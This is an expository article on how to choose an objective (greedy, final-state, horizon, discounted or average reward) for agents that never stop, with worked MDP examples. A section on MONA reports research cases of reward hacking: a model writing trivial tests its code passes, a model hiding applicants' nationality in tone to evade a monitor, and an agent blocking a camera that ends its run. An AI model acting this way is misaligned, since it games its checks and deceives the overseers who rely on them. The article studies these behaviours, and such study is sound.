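# Choosing what an agent that never stops should maximise

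## The choice a designer faces when an agent never stops

In computer science, an agent is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them to meet objectives set by its designer, without a person directing each action. Some agents do one job and halt. Others, such as thermostats, web servers and nuclear reactor controllers, have no planned end. To make such an agent act well, a designer usually begins with a utility function, which assigns a number to each state of the world, or to each whole course of events, as a measure of how good it is. The utility function and the probabilities of the outcomes determine what an agent should do if it makes a single decision and then halts. If it runs without end, the designer must also decide which stretch of time counts and how to weigh earlier utility against later utility.

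A criterion is a rule that ranks the agent's possible ways of behaving by the states or rewards they produce over time. Researchers in operations research, control theory and artificial intelligence have worked with several criteria since the 1950s. Two criteria can lead to different actions in the same situation, even with the same facts and numbers.

### Agents without a planned end

A compiler is the standard example of a program that ends. Wooldridge points out in *Intelligent Agents* that a compiler's author can state its goal as a condition that must be true when the program terminates, after it has turned source text into machine code. A thermostat never reaches such a point. Its sensor signals either "too cold" or "temperature OK", the thermostat switches the heater on or off, and then the next signal arrives. The module that keeps a legged robot upright, described under *Planning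 Horizon* in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, is an even clearer example. It cannot stop once the robot is stable, because the robot would then fall over.

People call such agents "reactive", but the word has two meanings. In the lecture slides *Intelligent Agents* (Payne, 2013), a reactive system is one that interacts continually with its environment and responds to changes there in time for the response to be useful. Wooldridge also describes "purely reactive" agents, which decide using only the present. A thermostat fits both descriptions, which may be why people confuse them, but an agent can fit one without the other. A web server that records who has logged in runs indefinitely and depends on its memory. A program that plays noughts and crosses by looking up the current board in a table needs no memory of earlier moves, and its game ends after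 at most nine moves. "Memoryless" is the better word for agents that ignore the past, which leaves "reactive" for any agent that interacts continually with its environment, with or without memory.

No machine runs for ever, so treating an agent's lifetime as infinite is a modelling decision. A designer makes it when they know of no last step that the agent's behaviour could aim at. This differs from not knowing when the last step will come. An agent travelling to an address will stop when it arrives, even if nobody can say beforehand how many steps the trip will take. Planners call this an indefinite horizon, where the horizon is the number of future steps that count in a decision. An agent with an infinite horizon has no such stopping point. The same textbook, under *Decision Processes*, concludes that utility at the end may be the wrong thing to look at, since the agent may never get there.

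### States, runs, rewards and policies

A *state* is a description of the world at one moment, and an *action* is something the agent can do in it. A *run* is the sequence of alternating states and actions that the agent passes through, which may never end. A *reward* is a number that measures how good one step is, and a negative reward is a penalty.

The usual model that combines these is the *Markov decision process*, in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, stress that this is a property of the model, not of the thing being modelled. If earlier events do affect what happens next, the designer can often restore the property by including the relevant history in the current state, though this increases the number of states.

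A small example comes from *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*. Sam is either healthy or sick, and each weekend either relaxes or goes to a party. These are Sam's estimates:

| State | Action | Chance of being healthy next weekend | Reward now |
|---|---|---|---|
| healthy | relax | 0.95 | 7 |
| healthy | party | 0.70 | 10 |
| sick | relax | 0.50 | 0 |
| sick | party | 0.10 | 2 |

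A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action in each situation. In general, a policy can use everything the agent has observed so far, but a *stationary policy* uses only the current state. Sam has four stationary policies, because there are two possible actions in each of two states. One is "party when healthy, relax when sick", which might produce a run that begins healthy, party, healthy, party, sick, relax, with rewards of 10, 10 and 0.

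The table describes Sam's world completely, but it does not determine what Sam should do. Partying gives a higher reward than relaxing, by 3 when Sam is healthy and by 2 when Sam is sick. But it also makes Sam more likely to be sick the following weekend, and rewards are far lower when Sam is sick. Whether Sam should party depends on how much next weekend and all later weekends count.

### Utility of a state and utility of a run

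The simplest way to tell an agent what its designer wants is to attach a utility to each state. But an agent passes through many states, so the designer also needs a rule for turning their utilities into a value for the whole run. Payne lists some options: the lowest utility along the run, the highest, the sum, or the average. These rules can rank the same runs differently. For example, suppose one run passes through states with utilities 5, 5, 5, 5 and another through states with utilities 0, 9, 9, 1. The second run is better by the highest utility (9 against 5), but the first is better by the lowest (5 against 0) and by the sum (20 against 19).

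The alternative is to give the utility to the run directly. Both Payne and Nebel, Becker-Asano and Wölfl (2014), in *Abstract Architectures for Agents*, illustrate this with Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent pushes tiles into holes while holes appear and disappear at random. The utility of a run r is

u(r) = (number of holes filled in r) / (number of holes that appeared in r).

The score ranges from 0, for an agent that fills no holes, to 1, for an agent that fills them all. Adding up a fixed utility for each position on the grid along the run could not reproduce this score, because the same event can change the score by different amounts in different runs, even when the grid looks exactly the same. Suppose two holes have appeared and the agent has filled one of them. If a third appears and the agent fills it, the score rises from 1/2 to 2/3, a gain of about 0.17. If ten holes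 have appeared and the agent has filled six, filling an eleventh raises the score from 6/10 to 7/11, a gain of less than 0.04.

Utility on runs is more general, but Boutilier and colleagues remark that a function giving a value to every possible history can be cumbersome and unintuitive to specify. They then turn to a common simplification, in which each step has its own reward and the value of the run is the sum. Their example is an office robot that delivers mail. It gets 10 for each state in which no mail is waiting and it is carrying none, and loses 1 for each action other than staying put. In one short run, mail arrives and the robot picks it up, carries it to the office and hands it over. The run begins and ends in a state worth 10, with four actions in between that each lose 1, so its value is 20 − 4 = 16.

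Some wishes cannot be expressed as such a sum without changing the state. For example, a designer may want mail to sit for no more than ten minutes, but a state that records only the presence of mail leaves out how long it has been there. The designer can again enlarge the state, this time by adding the waiting time. The same method works for Tileworld. If the state includes the number of holes that have appeared and the number filled, the designer can make each step's reward equal to the change in the ratio of filled holes to holes that have appeared (taking the ratio as 0 before the first hole appears). The rewards then add up to the final score. On an endless run, though, the counts grow without limit, so no finite set of states can represent them.

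That hints at a larger problem with the Tileworld formula. Both sets of slides assume that every run ends, so the agent's tally of holes is finite. If holes keep appearing for ever, the formula divides one infinite number by another. An agent that fills every hole and an agent that fills every second hole both fill infinitely many out of infinitely many, so the formula cannot distinguish them. The designer can repair this by calculating the ratio after each new hole and taking the value it settles to, which is 1 for the first agent and 1/2 for the second. But the designer has then added a rule for how to treat time that was not in the original utility function.

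Chance, by contrast, causes no special trouble. When a policy can lead to several runs, the standard procedure is to multiply each run's utility by its probability and add the results to get the policy's expected utility. In one of Payne's exercises, one agent gets a run worth 8 with probability 0.4 and a run worth 11 with probability 0.6, for an expected utility of 9.8. Another gets 70, 9 or 10 with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, for an expected utility of 15.8, so it ranks higher even though it will usually get 10 or less. This procedure presupposes that each run already has a utility, so the designer still needs a way to assign one to a run that never ends.

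### Why the total does not rank endless runs

Adding up all the rewards and preferring the policy with the larger sum doesn't always work when an agent never stops. An agent that receives 1 at every step and another that receives 2 at every step both have infinite totals, so comparing the sums does not favour the second.

1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

2 + 2 + 2 + … = ∞

If one agent earns 1 at every step and another earns 2, their totals after n steps are n and 2n. Both totals grow without limit, so the agents are tied under "maximise total reward". They would still be tied if the gap were wider. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* makes the same point with an endless stream of $1 payments and an endless stream of $100 payments. Losses also tie, since losing 1 at every step and losing 100 at every step both total minus infinity. An endless sequence that alternates between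 +1 and −1 has no total, because its running sum keeps switching between 1 and 0.

This is normal for an agent that keeps earning rewards. For example, Sam's four stationary policies all have infinite expected total reward, because none of them produces negative rewards and each keeps producing positive ones for as long as Sam follows it. So maximising total reward gives Sam no reason to prefer any of the four.

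Total reward works as a measure when the rewards eventually stop. Suppose an agent loses 1 for each step and gains 10 on reaching a goal, after which it receives no further rewards. Reaching the goal in four steps gives a total of 6 and reaching it in seven gives 3, so the total correctly ranks the quicker route higher. Boutilier and colleagues explain that the total stays bounded in problems of this kind as long as the agent is certain to reach the goal, even if no limit can be set on the number of steps in advance. The stabilisation module and the web server have no such goal.

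Replacing sums with a verdict of success or failure does not always help either. Payne describes maintenance tasks, in which the designer names a set of bad states and the agent succeeds on a run if it avoids all of them. A designer might naturally give a reactor controller utility 1 for a run in which the reactor never blows up and 0 for any other. This utility function is well defined for an infinite run, but it can fail to rank a safer controller above a more dangerous one. Suppose one controller has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster at every step and another has a 1 in 100 chance. If both run for ever, disaster comes with probability 1 in either case, so both have an expected utility of 0, even though the safer one lasts ten times as long on average.

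An agent that receives 2, 2, 2, … is better off at every step than one that receives 1, 1, 1, …, and a designer can see that without adding anything up. A sensible criterion ought to rank them the same way. But comparing runs step by step only helps when one is at least as good as the other at every step. Most choices worth thinking about involve giving something up early to get something later, or the reverse, and a step-by-step comparison can't rank those options.

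### The candidate criteria

The main proposals are these.

- Next state: choose the action whose immediate result has the highest expected utility.
- Final state: judge a run only by the utility of the state in which it ends.
- Fixed horizon: add up the expected rewards of the next h steps and ignore everything after them. The agent may count the h steps down to zero, or it may look h steps ahead afresh each time it acts, which is planning with a *receding horizon*.
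- Discounted sum: multiply a reward that lies t steps in the future by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1, and add up the results: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ….
- Long-run average, or *gain*: divide the total of the first n rewards by n, and take the limit as n grows.
- Bias: among policies with the greatest gain, prefer the one with the greatest *bias*, the total by which its rewards from a given starting state exceed or fall short of the long-run average.
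- Blackwell optimality: prefer a policy that is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1.

### Three paths, three answers

In 1996, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore published *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field of that name, in which agents learn from rewards by trial and error. The criteria that had received most of the attention by then were a fixed horizon, a discounted sum and the long-run average. The survey uses a small example to compare these criteria. An agent chooses one of three paths. It has no more choices after that, and chance plays no part.

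- The 2-path gives nothing for 2 steps, then 2 per step for ever.
- The 10-path gives nothing for 5 steps, then 10 per step for ever.
- The 11-path gives nothing for 6 steps, then 11 per step for ever.

Total reward is infinite on all three paths, so it can't rank them. Comparing them step by step can't either, because each path is ahead of each of the others at some point. For example, the 2-path gives a reward while the other two still give nothing, and the 10-path gives a reward one step before the 11-path does.

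Take a horizon of five steps. With the steps numbered from 0, the agent counts the rewards of steps 0 to 4. On the 2-path three of these steps pay 2 each, which makes 6. The 10-path and the 11-path have paid nothing yet, so both score 0, and the agent takes the 2-path. (The formula that Kaelbling and colleagues print runs from step 0 to step h, which would take in a sixth reward when h is 5, but their totals of 6, 0 and 0 count five. The detail matters, since a sixth reward would already put the 10-path ahead.)

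Now take the discounted sum with γ = 0.9. A path that pays c at every step from step d onward has the value

cγᵈ + cγᵈ⁺¹ + cγᵈ⁺² + … = cγᵈ / (1 − γ).

Dividing by 1 − 0.9 is the same as multiplying by ten, so the 2-path is worth 2 × 0.9² × 10 = 16.2, the 10-path 10 × 0.9⁵ × 10 = 59.0, and the 11-path 11 × 0.9⁶ × 10 = 58.5. The 10-path has the highest value, by about one per cent. The 11-path gives a tenth more reward per step, but its extra step of waiting multiplies its value by 0.9, which slightly more than cancels the advantage.

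The initial wait does not affect the long-run average. After n steps, the 11-path's total reward is 11 × (n − 6), and dividing this by n gives an average that approaches 11 as n grows. By the same reasoning, the 2-path averages 2 and the 10-path averages 10, so the agent takes the 11-path.

| Path | Total over 5 steps | Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per step after 2 steps of nothing | **6** | 16.2 | 2 |
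| 10 per step after 5 steps of nothing | 0 | **59.0** | 10 |
| 11 per step after 6 steps of nothing | 0 | 58.5 | **11** |

The agent here knows everything about its situation, including every reward, and calculates without error under each criterion, so better information or a faster computer would not make the three answers agree. Kaelbling and colleagues conclude that a designer should choose the criterion, and its horizon or discount factor, carefully in any application. They do not recommend one criterion, and they describe the relative usefulness of discounting and bias optimality as still under debate.

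## Maximising the next state or the final state

The simplest rule looks one step ahead. In the current state s, the agent chooses the action a that gives the next state s′ the highest expected utility,

Σ P(s′ | s, a) U(s′),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that a leads from s to s′.

If the designer assigns rewards to steps instead of utilities to states, the corresponding rule is to take the action with the highest immediate reward. Researchers call both versions greedy, or myopic. The reward version is the same as maximising a discounted sum with γ = 0. It avoids infinite totals on endless runs because the agent never adds rewards across steps.

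In the three-path example, the next step gives no reward on any path, so a greedy agent has no reason to prefer the 11-path to the 2-path. If the program breaks ties by taking the first option on its list, whether the agent receives 2 or 11 per step forever depends on the order in which somebody typed the options.

Sam's case is worse because the immediate rewards differ and favour the worse action. Partying has a higher immediate reward than relaxing in both states, so a greedy Sam parties every weekend. Suppose Sam is sick and will party next weekend whatever happens. Over the two weekends, partying now gives an expected reward of 2 + (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2) = 4.8, while relaxing now gives 0 + (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2) = 6, so the greedy choice is already worse over two weekends. In the long run, Sam is healthy one weekend in four by always partying, compared with ten in eleven by always relaxing.

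Now suppose the designer scores states instead, with 1 for healthy and 0 for sick. Relaxing gives the better chance of health from either state, so the same greedy rule now produces the opposite behaviour, and the agent relaxes every weekend. Health is valuable to Sam partly because of the later weekends it makes possible, and a state's score can include that later value, unlike a score for this weekend's enjoyment.

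*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that there is no limit to how much reward a greedy agent can lose over any run of two or more steps. The idea can be reconstructed with a simple example. For any scoring that ranks action a above action b in some state, there is a possible world in which a leads to a dead end with no reward, while b leads to a step with reward M. The greedy agent takes a and gets 0, however large M is. The argument assumes that the score ignores what follows the action, so it doesn't apply to an agent whose scores already include the future.

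### When one step is enough

Maximising only the next state is optimal if the agent's actions have no effect on the states after it. Those later states then add the same amount to every option, so they don't change which option is best.

The standard example is a row of gambling machines, each of which pays 1 with its own fixed probability and 0 otherwise. If the agent knows the probabilities, it should always play the machine with the highest one. Kaelbling and colleagues describe the more usual problem, in which the agent doesn't know them and has to learn by playing. Suppose one machine is known to pay 60% of the time, and the agent has never tried the other and considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. The untried machine has an expected payment of 0.5, so a greedy agent never plays it and never finds out whether it is better, although there is a 40% chance that it is. The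 state should include what the agent knows about the machines, because that knowledge changes as it plays even though the machines stay the same. Trying the second machine is worth more when more plays remain.

One-step choice is also optimal if the utilities of states already include everything that comes later. To see why, start with the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … and rewrite it as

r₀ + γ(r₁ + γr₂ + …).

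The bracket is another discounted sum, starting one step later. Let V(s) be the highest expected discounted sum that any policy can achieve from state s. The first action earns r(s, a) and takes the agent to some state s′. From there the best it can achieve is V(s′), because in a Markov decision process the possibilities open to the agent in s′ don't depend on how it got there. So the best value from s comes from the best first action followed by the best continuation:

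V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

This is Bellman's equation. An agent that knows V and always takes the action that maximises the bracketed term follows an optimal policy, although it never looks beyond the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state, r is the same for every action, so the choice reduces to the next-state rule with V as the utility.

For Sam with γ = 0.8, solving the equation gives V(healthy) = 35.7 and V(sick) = 23.8. These values produce the following totals:

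| State | Action | Reward now | 0.8 × expected V of the next state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| healthy | relax | 7 | 28.1 | 35.1 |
| healthy | party | 10 | 25.7 | **35.7** |
| sick | relax | 0 | 23.8 | **23.8** |
| sick | party | 2 | 20.0 | 22.0 |

With a discount factor of 0.8, Sam should party when healthy and relax when sick, but with 0.99 Sam should relax even when healthy. Bellman's equation lets an agent act well by looking one step ahead, but the designer still has to choose the criterion, here the discounted sum, and a discount factor before calculating V.

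### A judge in place of outcomes

The values in Bellman's equation come from the rewards the agent can collect later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes getting them from a judge instead, to address reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by behaving in a way its designer would not want. Some reward hacks need several steps, with an early action that looks harmless and a later one that exploits it. An agent trained to maximise total reward can discover such plans even when its supervisors don't understand them.

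MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent learns to maximise

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ, the approval, is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. The formula has the same shape as the bracket in Bellman's equation, with approval standing where γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) stood. The overseer can be a person or another model, but must predict the action's usefulness without seeing how things turn out. Training then gives the agent no incentive to set up a later reward, except in ways the overseer can recognise as useful.

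If the approval equals the true optimal value of what follows, one-step choice is optimal, as Farquhar and colleagues prove directly from Bellman's equation. They also show that an imperfect judge can be good enough, because if the approval reflects the value of following some expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. For example, if the judge's policy is always to relax and γ = 0.8, following that policy is worth 32.8 to a healthy Sam and 21.9 to a sick one. Combining these values with the immediate rewards gives a healthy Sam 33.6 for partying and 32.8 for relaxing, and a sick Sam 20.4 for partying and 21.9 for relaxing. Sam therefore parties when healthy and relaxes when sick, which is the optimal policy and better than the judge's.

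Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Both methods received the same rewards, but only ordinary reinforcement learning let rewards from later steps influence earlier actions in training.

In the first experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

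Another model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, but a monitor penalised any mention of it. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through tone, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality. The MONA model's performance did not, and it scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

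The last setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera and push in both boxes, but the MONA agent did not.

These small settings were built to make multi-step hacks possible, so they show that the mechanism works but not how often it would matter. The source of the approval was critical. One version of the loan task based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model actually reached from the summary. The agent learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summaries, and the hacking came back.

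MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as writing code that simply lists the expected answers in the programming task. The agent still has a reason to mislead the judge about its current action. It also misses good plans that the judge can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts first took for a blunder. They advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, for which they thought monitoring was enough, and proposed it for much more capable ones.

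Much depends on how good a judge one can build. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) starts from the original team's released results, in which an agent given ordinary training hacked in 91.5% of runs. With MONA and a perfect judge, it never hacked and did the intended thing in 99.9% of runs. Heath then replaced the perfect judge with one trained on examples. In the best run there was still no hacking, but the agent did the intended thing only 11.9% of the time. It's unclear how much of that drop is due to the judge, because Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original work, and mostly reports single runs. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that a learned judge is safe.

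### Judging a run by its last state

The final-state rule picks the policy with the highest expected utility of the last state. It suits a compiler, whose users care about the machine code it produces. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) gives chess, tennis and freestyle swimming as other cases where only the result matters, and contrasts them with gymnastics and diving, where judges score the whole performance.

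They show that if someone's preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility and depend only on where a run starts and ends, each state s has a number φ(s), called its potential. The utility of a run is then the potential of its last state minus that of its first. The designer can provide this utility step by step by making each reward equal to the change in potential. For example, a run through states with potentials 3, 7, 2 and 9 gives rewards of +4, −5 and +7. The intermediate potentials cancel, so the total is 9 − 3 = 6.

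An agent that maximises only the utility of its final state has no reason to avoid detours. Boutilier and colleagues note that work on planning has generally treated all plans that reach the goal as equally good. By that standard, a robot that brings coffee after four steps does no better than one that brings it after four hundred. The usual remedy is to give a negative reward for each step, as in the earlier example where an agent loses 1 per step and gains 10 at the goal. The agent then maximises total reward instead of final-state utility. When chance affects the agent's moves, this is called a stochastic shortest path problem.

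### Tasks that are sure to end, but not when

These problems have an indefinite horizon. Designers model the end with a *stopping state*, which the agent can't leave and in which every further reward is zero. The condition for a bounded total is that the agent is certain to reach its goal, which here means that it reaches a stopping state with probability 1.

An agent can be certain to succeed eventually without being certain to succeed by any particular time. If each attempt a robot makes to move down a corridor works 90% of the time, the chance that it is still stuck after n attempts is 0.1ⁿ. No fixed number of attempts guarantees success, but the chance of being stuck forever is zero, and the robot needs 1.11 attempts on average.

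An agent with some chance of finishing at every step may still have a positive chance of never finishing. Suppose the chance of finishing is 1/4 on the first step, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third, and so on. The chance of never finishing is then (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)…, which is exactly 1/2. But the agent finishes with probability 1 if the world has finitely many states and the agent follows a stationary policy that can reach the stopping state from every one of them. Its chance of finishing within some fixed number of steps is then always at least some fixed positive amount, so the chance that it still hasn't finished shrinks to zero over time.

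If the agent might never finish, penalising each step can make the expected total useless for ranking policies. For example, a robot with a 1% chance of falling into a pit, where it loses 1 per step for ever, has an expected total of minus infinity, and so does a robot with a 50% chance of falling in.

A designer could drop the charges and maximise the probability of reaching the goal. But suppose the robot can't check whether it has succeeded, and each attempt to deliver the mail works 90% of the time. The probability of success is 0.9 with one attempt, 0.99 with two and 0.999 with three. Each further attempt raises that probability, so the best plan never ends. Boutilier and colleagues mention an alternative, accepting any plan whose probability of success exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, the robot tries twice and stops.

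### Runs with no last state

The final-state rule cannot be used for a thermostat or a robot's stabilisation module that is modelled as running for ever, because there is no final state to apply the utility function to.

Although every real machine is eventually switched off, maximising only the state at that moment ignores all the earlier states. For example, if a thermostat will be switched off on 1 May and its designer scores only the temperature at switch-off, it can leave the house cold all winter and start heating on 30 April. If the switch-off time is random, any state might be the last, which is one of the reasons people give for discounting.

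A more promising repair starts from the first T steps of an endless run, called a prefix, which has a last state and therefore a utility. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh define the utility of an infinite run as the limit of its prefixes' utilities as T grows. This sometimes works well. For example, if each state on the three paths has a utility equal to the reward it gives, the utilities converge to 2, 10 and 11, and the agent takes the 11-path.

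Now take a room that a thermostat keeps alternating between comfortable, with utility 1, and slightly cold, with utility 0. The utilities of the prefixes are

1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …

and they approach no number. A second room goes 10, 9, 10, 9, … and is better at every step, but it has no limit either, so the rule can't rank it above the first. Nothing about this is exotic, since switching back and forth is what a thermostat normally does. Nor does chance help. Whichever stationary policy Sam follows, Sam will with probability 1 keep moving between health and sickness for ever, so the utility of the current state never settles.

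One could use the lowest value that the sequence keeps coming back to. This gives 0 for the first room and 9 for the second, which is the right order. But a room comfortable for 999 steps in every thousand scores 0, the same as one always cold. Using the highest value that the sequence keeps coming back to gives this room 1, the same as a room that is always comfortable.

Another option is to calculate the expected utility of the state at step T and let T grow. This works for Sam, whose chance of being healthy approaches 10/11 under constant relaxing and 1/4 under constant partying. It fails for the alternating room, where nothing is random, so the expected utility at each step is just the utility.

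Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh acknowledge that the limit might not exist. Their result that some memoryless policy is optimal assumes that every policy has a value, which can fail. Their general form of utility lets each step multiply the utility of everything after it. If rewards alternate between +1 and −1, the running total approaches 1/1.9, or about 0.53, with a multiplier of 0.9, but has no limit with a multiplier of 1. A designer can guarantee a limit by making later rewards count for less, but that is a choice about how to weigh time. Even where a limit of state utilities exists, it does not depend on delay, so a room that becomes comfortable after ten years scores the same as one that takes ten minutes.

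### How the wrong rule shows in behaviour

An agent mistakenly built to maximise only the next state's reward won't accept a small loss now for a large gain later. A robot vacuum cleaner, for instance, might keep cleaning until its battery is flat, because at each step cleaning earns a reward and driving to the charger does not. When every immediate reward is zero, the agent's options tie, so its choice may depend on the order in which they are listed.

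Wang and colleagues looked for this pattern in agents built on a language model, LLaMA 3.1 8B. The agents answered questions by moving through a network of facts, one link at a time. The network always contained a path to the answer, but some links were traps that scored well at once and led away from it. Greedy agents, which chose each link by its immediate score, often fell into a trap on the first move and rarely recovered. Keeping several promising paths open helped only a little, while looking ahead helped a lot. This was a small model from 2024, and language models in general may not choose greedily, since they can consider later steps in their written reasoning. The researchers also ran a test that a designer could borrow, in which they forced the agents' first move. After a correct move, the greedy agents did as well as the ones that looked ahead, but after a trap, every agent failed.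 If correcting one early choice repairs the rest of the run, the agent is probably capable enough but giving too little weight to what comes later.

Scoring an agent only by its final state, when earlier states also matter, leads it to neglect them. The agent may take needlessly long routes, or let conditions deteriorate until shortly before an inspection. It also has a reason to interfere with whatever ends the run, by stopping early while things look good or delaying the end while they look bad. In Camera Dropbox, an agent learned to block the camera because keeping the run going earned more reward, though that reward was a total over the run, not a score for the final state.

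Another check, which needs only a recording of the agent at work, is to score that recording as if it had ended after 1,000 steps, and again as if it had ended after 1,001. For the alternating room, one score is 0 and the other is 1, although the thermostat behaved the same way throughout.

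## Planning a fixed number of steps ahead

Planning with a fixed horizon lies between judging only the next state and judging only the last one. The cut-off can either be a set date, which gets closer as the agent acts, or stay the same number of steps ahead.

With a *fixed lifetime* of m steps, numbered from 0, the agent at step k maximises the expected value of

rₖ + rₖ₊₁ + … + rₘ₋₁.

The sum loses a term each time the agent acts. With a receding horizon of h steps, the agent maximises the expected value of

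rₖ + rₖ₊₁ + … + rₖ₊ₕ₋₁,

which always has h terms. A student revising for an exam in June has a fixed lifetime. A shopkeeper who works out every morning what to order for the coming week has a receding horizon.

Kaelbling and colleagues recommend the fixed lifetime for systems with a hard deadline. An agent that never stops has no deadline to set m by, so its designer usually uses a receding horizon, also called a *rolling horizon*, in which the agent always plans the same number of steps ahead. *Rolling horizon procedures in nonhomogeneous Markov decision processes* (1992) describes this as by far the most common planning procedure in practice.

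### Working backwards from the last step

Both versions need the best action with n steps left, and *backward induction* finds it by starting at the end. With no steps left there is nothing to earn, so V₀(s) = 0 for every state s. With n steps left, the best total is

Vₙ(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₙ₋₁(s′) ].

This is Bellman's equation without the discount factor and with a countdown added. Each round uses only the results of the round before.

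Take Sam again. On the last weekend only the immediate reward counts, so Sam parties, whether healthy or sick. With two weekends left, a healthy Sam who relaxes can expect 7 + (0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 2) = 16.6, and one who parties can expect 10 + (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2) = 17.6. Carrying on in the same way gives these totals, with the better action in bold:

| Weekends left | Healthy, relax | Healthy, party | Sick, relax | Sick, party |
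|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | **10** | 0 | **2** |
| 2 | 16.6 | **17.6** | **6** | 4.8 |
| 3 | 24.02 | **24.12** | **11.8** | 9.16 |
| 4 | **30.50** | 30.42 | **17.96** | 15.03 |

A healthy Sam should party with three weekends left and relax with four. Relaxing gives 3 less reward now but raises the chance of being healthy next weekend by 0.25, so it is better when starting next weekend healthy is worth over 12 more than starting it sick. The advantage of starting healthy is 8 with one weekend left, 11.6 with two and 12.32 with three, and it keeps rising towards 12.73. So a healthy Sam should also relax with more than four weekends left.

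With a fixed lifetime of ten weekends, Sam relaxes for seven and then, if healthy, parties for the last three. With a receding horizon of three, Sam parties on every healthy weekend forever, because the plan always has three weekends left. With a receding horizon of four, Sam never parties.

One extra step of planning can matter even more when the agent has something to learn. Kaelbling and colleagues apply backward induction to gambling machines by including the record of wins and losses in the state. In the earlier example, one machine is known to pay 60% of the time and the agent has never tried the other. With three plays left, trying the new machine first gives an expected total of 1.78, against 1.80 for staying with the familiar one. With four plays left, the totals are 2.43 and 2.40. An agent with a receding horizon of three therefore never tries the new machine, however many plays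 it makes.

### Where the three paths change places

In the three-path example, the total rewards over h steps are 2(h − 2), 10(h − 5) and 11(h − 6), once h is large enough for every path to have started giving rewards. The agent makes its only choice at the start, so it takes the same path whether it has a fixed lifetime of h steps or a receding horizon of h steps.

| Steps counted | 2-path | 10-path | 11-path |
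|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | **2** | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | **6** | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 8 | **10** | 0 |
| 15 | 26 | **100** | 99 |
| 16 | 28 | **110** | **110** |
| 17 | 30 | 120 | **121** |
| 1,000 | 1,996 | 9,950 | **10,934** |

With a horizon of one or two steps, all three paths score 0. The 2-path is best for horizons of 3 to 5 steps and the 10-path for 6 to 15. At 16 steps the 10-path and the 11-path tie, and from 17 onwards the 11-path leads by one more point with each added step.

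The last row contradicts the survey that the example comes from. Kaelbling and colleagues write that the second path is optimal over a horizon of 1,000 steps, but with these delays the third path's total reward is 984 higher. This looks like a mistake in the survey, since the delays are hardly in doubt. They follow from the survey's own discounted values. With γ = 0.9, a path that gives a reward of 11 per step is worth 58.5 only if the rewards start after exactly six steps.

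### Plans that the agent drops

An agent is *time consistent* if it still wants to carry out its plan when the time comes. People are often not time consistent. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) give the example of someone who would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but who, 30 days later, takes $100 that day over $110 the next, even though only the date has changed.

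An agent is time-inconsistent if it departs from its plan even though the plan already accounted for what has happened. Changing actions over time is not enough. Sam, with ten weekends to live, switches from relaxing to partying near the end, but that switch was in the plan from the first weekend.

A receding horizon can cause this, and *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) gives an example where the result is as bad as possible. An agent can wait or collect. It can collect only once, and if it collects at step k (counting from 1 here), it receives (k − 1)/k. The reward is 0 at step 1, 1/2 at step 2, 2/3 at step 3, and so on towards 1. Suppose the agent plans two steps ahead.

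- At step 1, collecting now gives 0, and waiting once and then collecting gives 1/2. The agent waits.
- At step 2, collecting now gives 1/2, and waiting once more gives 2/3. The agent waits.
- At step 3, the figures are 2/3 and 3/4, and the agent waits again.

At every step the agent plans to collect at the next one, so it never collects anything. A longer receding horizon doesn't help, because an agent that looks 1,000 steps ahead always plans to collect at the thousandth step.

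With a fixed lifetime of ten steps, the same agent plans to collect at step 10, for a reward of 9/10. It still has this plan at step 5, and it collects at step 10.

Lattimore and Hutter prove a general result that explains the difference. Suppose that at each moment an agent gives every future step a weight and maximises the weighted sum of expected rewards. The agent is time consistent in every environment exactly when its later weights are the original ones multiplied by a constant, so that the relative importance of any two future steps stays the same as they come nearer.

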